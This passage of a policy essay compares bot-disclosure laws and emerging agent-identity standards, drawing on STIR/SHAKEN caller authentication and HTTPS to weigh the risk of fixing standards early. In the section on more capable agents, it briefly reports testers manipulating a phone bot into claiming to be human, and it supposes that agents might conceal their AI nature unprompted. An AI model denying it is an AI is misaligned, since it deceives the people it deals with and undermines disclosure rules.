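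Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots used in trade that a reasonable consumer could mistake for a human. New York and California then regulated companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York requires these chatbots to remind users during long conversations that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243 requires a notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and lets people harmed by a violation sue.

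| Law, and when it took effect | Trigger | Duty | Who has the duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001, July 2019 | Deception by bot over a sale or vote | Don't deceive; disclosure prevents liability | The person using the bot | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Utah, revised May 2025 | A clear question from a consumer, or high-risk use in a regulated occupation | Say that it is AI | The business or professional | Up to $2,500 per violation |
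| Maine, September 2025 | A chatbot in trade that could mislead a reasonable consumer | Give clear notice | Whoever uses the chatbot in trade | Remedies under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| New York, November 2025 | Use of a companion chatbot | Give notice at the start and every three hours | The company that operates it | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243, January 2026 | A companion chatbot that could mislead a reasonable person | Give notice; remind known minors every three hours | The company that operates it | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
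| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), August 2026 | An AI system that deals directly with people, unless this is obvious | Design the system so that people know | The system's provider | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For small and medium-sized companies, the EU maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

Nearly all the American laws in the table assume a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Utah's basic rule applies when a consumer asks a chatbot whether it is human, but nobody asks that of an agent filling in a web form. SB 243 excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service or its own operations. The laws on companion chatbots protect a lonely or suicidal user from a product the user chose, whereas agent IDs mainly protect other people from someone else's agent.

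### What the EU expects of agents

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. It did give generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark their output so that software can detect it (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* gives a later date, 2 February 2027, for making watermark detection work across different systems.

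The AI Act doesn't use the word "agent". Conventus Law reports that the European Commission considered adding agents to the Act through the Omnibus and decided not to. The Commission instead covered them in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), under which an agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting.

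A company often can't predict whether its agent will deal with a person, so the Commission wants such an agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. It also wants the agent to identify itself as an AI to its own user at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or relies on another AI system's output.

Direct exchanges between software systems are exempt if their output isn't meant to reach a person. If Ana's agent phones a hotel in Lyon to change her booking, it has to tell the clerk that it is an AI acting for Ana. But if it makes the same change through the hotel's programming interface, Article 50(1) doesn't require it to disclose anything. Much of what agents do, and most of the fraud and intrusion that worries website operators, involves no conversation with a human.

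The methods of disclosure differ too. The Commission doesn't accept a machine-readable mark as sufficient notice if the person can't perceive it, so a signed web request would not by itself satisfy Article 50(1). A spoken "I'm an AI assistant" doesn't help a server decide whether to admit an agent.

The requirement to name the person behind the agent may not survive a legal challenge, because Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines will still influence companies because they are intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. The Slovenian regulator's guidance for companies, AKOS's *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi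 osebami*, already discusses agents that interact with people.

### From "I am a bot" to an identity

A hotel clerk who hears "I am a bot" learns that the caller is automated, but not which agent it is, who is responsible for it or what it is allowed to do.

| What the clerk may need to know | Disclosure under SB 1001 | Disclosure under the EU guidelines | Agent ID with an access token |
|---|---|---|---|
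| Is the caller software? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whom does it act for? | No | Yes, as a claim | Yes |
| Which agent instance is it? | No | No | Yes |
| May it change this booking? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the hotel check the answer? | No | Only if the agent also presents a credential | Yes, with suitable software |

A duty to disclose that a caller is a bot can work without proof, but a duty to say whom the bot represents needs a way to verify the answer. A human caller rarely gains anything by pretending to be a bot, so the clerk can usually believe an agent that says it is one. A fraudster, however, gains a lot by pretending to act for someone else. If people get used to hearing "I'm an AI assistant calling for your bank", criminals can use the same sentence.

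California has long required more disclosure in automated phone calls than from bots. The committee's analysis of AB 410 describes a state rule that a live person must introduce a prerecorded call, give the business's name, address and telephone number, and ask whether the listener agrees to hear the message. If the caller tells the truth, the recipient of a nuisance call knows which business to complain about. But the rule gives the listener no way to check the name, a weakness that phone companies later tried to reduce by authenticating the caller's number.

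Naming the person behind an agent also reduces that person's privacy in a way that saying "I am a bot" does not. Someone might want an agent to ask a clinic about its prices, or a landlord about a flat, without revealing their name. The Commission's guidance does not distinguish an inquiry from a contract, although accountability matters much more once the agent has committed someone to pay.

### Proposals to require agent identification

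The EU guidelines contain the clearest attempt to extend a disclosure law into an identification system. Their examples of disclosure include agents that reveal their AI identity in a verifiable way, as far as this is feasible. A footnote suggests the EU's digital identity wallets, which are apps that hold officially recognised credentials, and a proposed version for businesses. These could store signed statements of an agent's identity, attributes and authorisations. If Ana's agent sent the hotel such a statement, the hotel's software could check most of what the clerk needs to know. However, the guidelines are non-binding and give this only as an example of good practice, so no company has to do it.

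The American disclosure laws in the table don't require an agent to identify itself as a particular agent, and AB 410 would not have either. A federal bill from the time of SB 1001, which never became law, would have given platforms a larger role. According to *A New Law Makes Bots Identify Themselves*, it would have required owners of social media sites to plan how to make bot owners identify their bots. This would have involved the companies best placed to act, but the essay warned that small platforms might struggle to comply.

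Security proposals start from access to computer systems. On 10 August 2026, Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, told a conference in Tampa that agencies needed to "start with a common identity system" for AI agents. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) described this as a digital birth certificate for agents. Cossa was referring to the government's own networks. Agencies had no shared identity system for agents, and his office planned to begin testing tools in the autumn.

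Cossa wants each agent to have an identity so that the system can apply detailed rules about what that agent may reach, not to keep people from mistaking software for a human. US agencies have been adopting "zero trust", under which users and devices must keep proving who they are and get as little access as possible. Cossa said agents had disrupted this approach because they need wide access to work independently. The same need makes access tokens hard to limit as agents become more useful.

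An employer can impose such a system far more easily than a legislature. An intelligence agency, for example, owns its network, chooses the software and can disconnect anything that lacks a credential. It also doesn't have to protect anonymous speech there. The NIST project on agent identity likewise starts inside organisations, but it would demonstrate methods without requiring anyone to use them.

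The bodies McConvey names as working on trust in agents include GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the codes companies use to identify themselves in financial transactions; the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards; and iProov, which sells face verification. Industry is leading this work, and the law does not require it. A company code could show which firm is responsible for an agent, but the firm would still need to link the code to each agent and record what it had authorised the agent to do.

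Arbel and colleagues want a legal mandate, and they start from liability. Without the certificate they propose for AI-run companies, an agent could not make a binding contract. This rule would create a stronger incentive than a fine for failing to disclose, because the other party would have its own reason to check for the certificate.

### Duties that survive more capable agents

SB 1001, the 2018 law, becomes harder to apply as agents act more independently, because it depends on what the person using the bot intended. In a test described in the committee's analysis, testers manipulated a phone bot from the company Bland AI into claiming to be human, although it had been instructed to disclose that it was AI. A more capable agent might hide that it is AI without being prompted, because people hang up on machines. Its user would not have intended to mislead anyone, so perhaps no one would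 have broken the law.

Duties based on design or results avoid this gap. AB 410 would have made the user ensure that the bot told the truth, and Article 50 makes the provider build a system that informs people. Neither requires proof of anyone's state of mind, which makes them better models for rules about agents. But AB 410 would have covered only the person who uses the bot, and Article 50(1) covers only the company that provides it. An agent ID scheme needs duties for both, because the provider controls the software and the operator knows what the agent is for.

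Some legal obstacles may shrink as agents improve. EFF also objected to AB 410 on free-speech grounds, and in response the committee cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 Supreme Court case. She suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as technology makes an AI system's output less connected to a human's own expression. If courts accept this, a disclosure rule for highly autonomous agents will be easier to defend than one for the simple bots of 2018. The EU's exception for obvious cases should also cover fewer systems over time. The Commission limits it to situations that leave almost no doubt that a person is dealing with AI, partly because people find it increasingly hard to tell AI from humans.

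These laws are weakest against operators who don't want to comply. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but the Commission treats a model on its own as a component, so the developer of an open-weight model has no duty under the article just for releasing it. The duty falls on whoever provides a working system built from the model, and a criminal who does so in secret is unlikely to add the notice. Detecting an undisclosed agent by its behaviour is no easier than it was when websites relied on CAPTCHAs.

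SB 1001 is a precursor of agent identification mainly because it established that people may have a right to know when they are dealing with software. It created no registry, credential or specialised regulator that an ID scheme could use. Article 50 is a closer precursor. It has large fines, anyone can complain about a violation, and national authorities and the EU's AI Office will have to learn how agents work in order to enforce it. Those offices could later check credentials as well as disclosure notices, but they would need a law that covers dealings between machines. They would also still depend on websites, banks and other services to detect agents that present no credential.

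## Caller ID authentication and the risk of fixing standards early

A law requiring agents to carry credentials would have to define what a credential contains, or let an industry body define it. Agents are changing quickly, so the definition could be out of date within a few years, when thousands of services might already depend on it.

### How a worse design can persist

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard theory of lock-in in a 1989 article on competing technologies. It applies to technologies with increasing returns, which become more valuable to each user as more people adopt them. Suppose a website is choosing between an old system for checking agents, which *m* other sites use, and a new one, which *n* others use. Let *a* and *b* be what the old and new systems would be worth to a site that used them alone, and let *r* be the value that each additional user adds. The site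 chooses the new system only if

*b* − *a* > *r*(*m* − *n*).

If each user adds one cent a month to a system's value, the new system has to be better by more than $50 a month to overcome a lead of 5,000 sites, and by more than $500 to overcome a lead of 50,000. In Arthur's model, adopters with different tastes arrive in random order. A few early adopters who happen to prefer the same technology can put it so far ahead that all later adopters choose it too, even if the other would have served them better in the long run.

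The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout, designed for early typewriters, survived because typists had learned it and employers had bought machines to match. He cited US Navy tests in which retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s, paid for itself within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. They argued that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak may have been involved in them, and they pointed to a 1956 government study in which retraining didn't pay. They also argued that keeping a slightly worse standard is sensible if replacing it would cost more than it gained, and that if replacement would be worthwhile, someone can usually profit from organising it.

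Critics of early agent standards need to show that a bad standard would be worth replacing and that nobody would replace it. The second is easier to show for agent IDs than for keyboards, because a typist who learns a faster layout gets the benefit, while much of the benefit of a better agent ID goes to people who had no part in choosing it, such as the owner of a website that an agent attacks.

David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

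### How phone companies sign calls

STIR/SHAKEN, the US system for authenticating caller ID, is a practical example of this. Scammers often "spoof" calls by making a false number appear on the recipient's phone. The TRACED Act of 2019 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to make phone companies adopt STIR/SHAKEN. Large companies had until 30 June 2021, and some smaller ones got longer.

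The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the process:

1. The caller's phone company creates a short record that contains the calling number, the company's name and a grade of A, B or C.
2. It signs the record with its private key.
3. The record travels with the call through any networks in between.
4. The recipient's phone company fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

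The grade, called an attestation level, indicates how much the signing company knows about the caller. The figures below come from TransNexus's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from hundreds of phone companies that buy the company's software.

| Level | What the signing company asserts | Share of calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
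| A | It knows the customer, who has a right to use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they have a right to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It knows neither, and only passed the call on | 8.0% | 7.8% |

To sign calls, a company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved certification authorities. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), makes the rules and can withdraw a company's authorisation. STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) says the system was left to industry partly because industry can react quickly. Its example is that many phone companies were removed and added in 2025, but those changes followed orders from the FCC. The example shows that an industry body can carry out a regulator's decisions quickly, but it is little evidence of whether the body would have acted alone.

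### What the signatures achieved

In August 2026, more than five years after the deadline, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus had recorded. The share of calls with an A attestation had risen to 33.8%, from 30.1% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*.

A major reason is that the record can travel only over internet-based phone networks. If any part of the route uses older switching equipment, the signature is lost, even if the companies at both ends did everything right. Small gaps add up as a call crosses more networks. If nine networks in ten can carry a signature and a call crosses three networks, only about 73% of signatures (0.9³) will arrive. TNS (2026), another company that sells call protection, found that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones. TransNexus'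 *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* reports that eight of the organisations that responded to an FCC review raised the problem of older networks.

The grades are informative, since a C-level call is about five times as likely as an A-level call to be a robocall. But A-level calls are much more common, and multiplying the columns in the table shows that about 39% of signed robocalls had an A. TransNexus doesn't give the share of robocalls that arrive signed. If its overall robocall rate of 3.2% includes unsigned calls, the share is about 43%, not far below the share for all calls.

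Some of these A grades are false. TransNexus found that the ten phone companies with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls had given an A to 71% of the calls they signed. A phone company grades its own paying customers, so it has a reason to be generous. Other A grades are accurate but still don't help, because a scammer can rent a real number and call from it. The FCC (2025) acknowledged that authentication can show people that a number is spoofed but "often does not let them know who is calling". An AI agent that calls from a properly rented number can also get an A.

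Signatures are more useful for tracing calls. Without one, investigators have to ask each phone company in turn where it got the call, and any of them can delay the trace. A signature names the company that signed, so investigators can start there. Even a C-level signature helps, because it often marks where a call entered the network. Tracing still depends on the signature staying attached to the call all the way, and GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* lists spoofing and poor signing by smaller carriers among the reasons it has worked less well than hoped.

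It's harder to tell whether people get fewer unwanted calls as a result. The FCC received 906,622 informal complaints under the TRACED Act's robocall provisions from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* calls a significant decrease. But the FCC also introduced call blocking and other measures in this period, and people may have stopped complaining.

### Rules added to close the gaps

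The FCC has spent much of the time since 2021 extending the rules around the signature.

| Gap | Later rule |
|---|---|
| Calls from abroad arrived unsigned | The US company that receives them must sign them |
| Companies in the middle of a route passed on unsigned calls | Some of these companies must sign them |
| Contractors signed calls for phone companies, which obscured who was responsible | The phone company must choose the grade and use its own certificate |
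| Companies with no plan against robocalls could still send calls | Other companies may accept calls only from those listed in an FCC database |

In May 2026, the FCC proposed to write the three grades into its own rules with requirements for each, end most of the remaining extensions, and make phone companies check the companies that send them calls. It has also reconsidered how to measure the system's success. In its first review, in 2022, the FCC asked only whether the system could authenticate caller ID, according to Mondaq's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). By 2025, it was asking whether to judge the system by its effect on illegal calls.

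The TRACED Act only partly locked in STIR/SHAKEN. It named the technology in law, as critics of early standards fear, but it also told the FCC to assess the technology every three years and let it revise or replace the system. Collingridge would probably have approved of that flexibility. The FCC has chosen to build on the original design, so the signature has been, in the terms used for agent infrastructure, more a base for extension than a finished tool. In October 2025, for example, the FCC proposed that phone companies show customers a verified caller name with some A-level calls.

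Lock-in to the old telephone network did the most damage. Carriers had invested in switching equipment that couldn't carry a signature, and small carriers had little reason to replace it early. STIR/SHAKEN's designers knew about this equipment but didn't support it, which let them start sooner but made the system's coverage depend on when other companies replaced their equipment.

### Agent standards at the end of 2026

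Nothing comparable to STIR/SHAKEN exists for agents yet. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative supports industry-led standards but cannot impose them on companies. In their concept paper, which drew more than 600 responses, Booth and colleagues left the basic design questions open. They asked whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisations.

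NIST took a firmer position in its August post, arguing that existing identity standards should be the foundation for agents, though they would have to evolve. A reader from Hushmesh, a company with a rival design, replied that agents dealing across organisations need a new foundation, because each service would otherwise have to trust the systems and staff behind every agent in a chain. The August post promised principles for "durable agentic design", and the next post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), appeared on 27 October. In November, according to Galluzzo's conference session, the demonstration project was still being planned. Publishing the principles first is fairly safe, because principles in a blog post are easy to revise, but it also means that nobody has yet tested them in the project.

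The IETF discussed agents in several sessions at IETF 127, its November meeting in San Francisco. The groups responsible for OAuth and for identifying software across multiple systems held a joint session. Another session, called AUDIT, covered delegation and how to trace what agents do.

One topic was an old assumption in OAuth. When a developer registers an app with a service, the app gets a client identifier. All copies of a phone app often share one identifier, which rarely matters because they run the same code and do much the same things. Flanagan, who attended the meeting, writes that the standards community hasn't always been precise about whether a client identifier refers to the software or to one running instance of it.

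Agents make this imprecision a problem, because a service that receives only the shared client identifier can't block one hijacked instance without blocking all the others. If an agent starts a subagent, it may also be unclear whether the service should treat the subagent as the same client or a new one.

Engineers could give every instance its own client identifier, but services would then have to register huge numbers of short-lived clients. Engineers could instead keep the existing identifier for the software and add a second one for the instance. This would be much easier to introduce, because services that don't support the second identifier could keep using the first. But services whose owners had no strong reason to update would continue to treat all instances alike, and the owners might never notice that anything was missing.

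Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and some of the proposals make opposite choices. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), which expired in November, gives each agent a permanent identifier and a permanent owner. *Agent Identity Registry* (IETF, 2026), an individual's draft rather than the IETF's own proposal, lets several registrars compete to issue identities and gives agents tied to secure hardware a higher level of trust than others. With this much disagreement, lock-in to a single design is still some way off, at least among public standards.

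### Which choices would be hard to undo

A design choice is hard to reverse if many parties must change at once, or if someone powerful benefits from keeping it.

| Design choice | Why it might stop fitting | What a change would require | Hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accountable human per agent | Teams share agents, and companies run thousands with little human direction | New liability rules, contracts and registries | Yes |
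| A single issuer | It excludes rivals, fails, or answers to one government | Every service has to accept other issuers | Yes |
| An operator fixed for life | Somebody sells the agent or its company | Links between old and new IDs in every incident database | Fairly |
| Permissions fixed when a token is issued | The agent's task changes as it works | Services have to check a live source | Fairly |
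| The signature method | Computers become able to break it | A software update, if signatures name their method | No |
| How long a credential lasts | Agents act too quickly for it | A new setting | No |

The assumption of one human per agent would be hard to remove because people outside the software would come to rely on it. Courts might use the named person to assign liability, and insurers might price policies on that basis. If an agent later served a whole department, someone would still have to enter a single name, and that person might have no real control over the agent. A format that allowed several names with different roles would take little more work at the start.

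A single issuer is hard to replace for a different reason, since it earns money and influence from its position. STIR/SHAKEN has 11 organisations that issue certificates, so a phone company that has a dispute with one issuer can go to another, but there is only one governance authority and no rival to appeal to. A single authority is tolerable for American phone numbers, which already fall under one regulator. But agents deal with services in many countries, and some governments would not accept an issuer controlled by another government.

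The Hood draft fixes each agent's owner, so a transfer of ownership produces a new agent identifier. This keeps responsibility for past actions clear, but the agent's history stays with its old identifier. An owner with a bad record could move its agents to a sister company and start afresh, unless the registry linked the two identifiers and counterparties followed the link. A service that strictly follows the draft would also refuse any request without an owner identifier, including requests from agents under a later scheme that had replaced that field.

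Permissions are easier to change than they look, because tokens expire. If a company stops issuing the old kind of delegation token, the last ones expire within hours or days. The services that read the tokens take longer to change, because each must be updated to check a live source for whether the permission is still valid.

New fields are usually easy to add because old software can ignore the ones it doesn't recognise. Ignoring an agent's version number is safe, but a service that ignored an $80 spending limit would accept a larger purchase. Some credential formats therefore let the issuer mark a field as critical, and software that doesn't understand a critical field must reject the credential. An agent standard without such a marker would be much harder to tighten later.

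### The cost of waiting

If standards are delayed, companies may settle the choice themselves. Websites, payment networks and agent developers need ways to deal with agents now and are already building their own. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private companies to provide most agent infrastructure because users will pay for agents they can control and use with other services. He also warns that companies may make their systems incompatible to keep customers, or favour some agents over others, though there was no evidence of either problem with agents when he wrote. The telephone industry offers a small example of how incompatibility could arise. Two trade associations told the FCC that proprietary schemes for displaying callers' names might splinter the market, and asked it to promote the open standard.

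For now, Chan recommends that governments let agents verify official identity documents, which only governments can make possible, and monitor whether private systems are secure, fair and compatible. He recommends against significant intervention unless problems appear, in which case governments could regulate, set up their own institutions, or bring companies together to write standards.

This division of labour is sensible for shopping and office work, but less reassuring for severe risks. Chan expects companies to have weaker incentives to build tools against systemic failures, such as emergency limits on agents' activity or shared monitoring that could reveal the same attack at many companies. He cites two precedents from finance in which safeguards followed a crisis. After the 1987 crash, US regulators standardised the circuit breakers that halt stock trading, and the council that watches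 for risks to the whole financial system was created after the 2008 crisis. If agent standards follow the same course, companies will have settled the commercial parts before anyone adds the parts meant for emergencies. This is a reason for early public involvement, even if governments don't write the standards.

Adopting a standard early also produces information that planning would not. Phone companies learned from using STIR/SHAKEN that their competitors would give out undeserved A grades, and the FCC could then write rules about it. Collingridge's dilemma is based on the assumption that people can't foresee the problems of a technology they haven't used. That is as much a reason to run trials as to avoid commitments.

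### Why HTTPS could arrive late

The web is the best evidence that security can be added after a standard is locked in. Its original protocol, HTTP, sent pages and passwords unencrypted. Netscape introduced the encrypted form, HTTPS, in the mid-1990s, when HTTP was already the standard. For years, most sites used HTTPS only for payments and logins, if at all, and half of page loads were not encrypted until about 2017. After that, HTTPS spread quickly. Chan credits private companies with leading the change and notes that better processors had made encryption cheaper. Free certificates and browser warnings also helped.

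HTTPS puts HTTP messages inside an encrypted connection, so a site could offer both HTTP and HTTPS while its visitors caught up. The browser and the website agree on which version of the encryption protocol to use at the start of each connection. This let engineers introduce better versions and, in 2020, let the main browsers drop two old ones. A standard for agents could work the same way, with version numbers and dates after which services stop accepting old credentials.

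A similar repair would probably be harder for agents. Encryption benefits both the site and the visitor, whereas an operator with something to hide benefits from having no ID. The web also had more than twenty years to make its repair. Open-weight models now match the abilities of closed ones within months, so a repair that took even a quarter as long would come after several generations of more capable agents.

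A standard is also easier to change when fewer parties have to upgrade. An HTTPS connection needs only the browser and the website to upgrade, because the networks between them can carry encrypted data without interpreting it. A telephone signature has to pass intact through every network on its route. Agent standards will include both kinds. When an agent signs a request to a website, the two ends can adopt a new version as soon as they're ready. But a planner might hire a subagent through one company, which uses a tool from another, which pays a third. The record of who authorised the work then has to pass intact through each handover, and one outdated service can lose it. Engineers can therefore settle request signatures early and correct them later, but they should be much slower to settle the format of a delegation chain.
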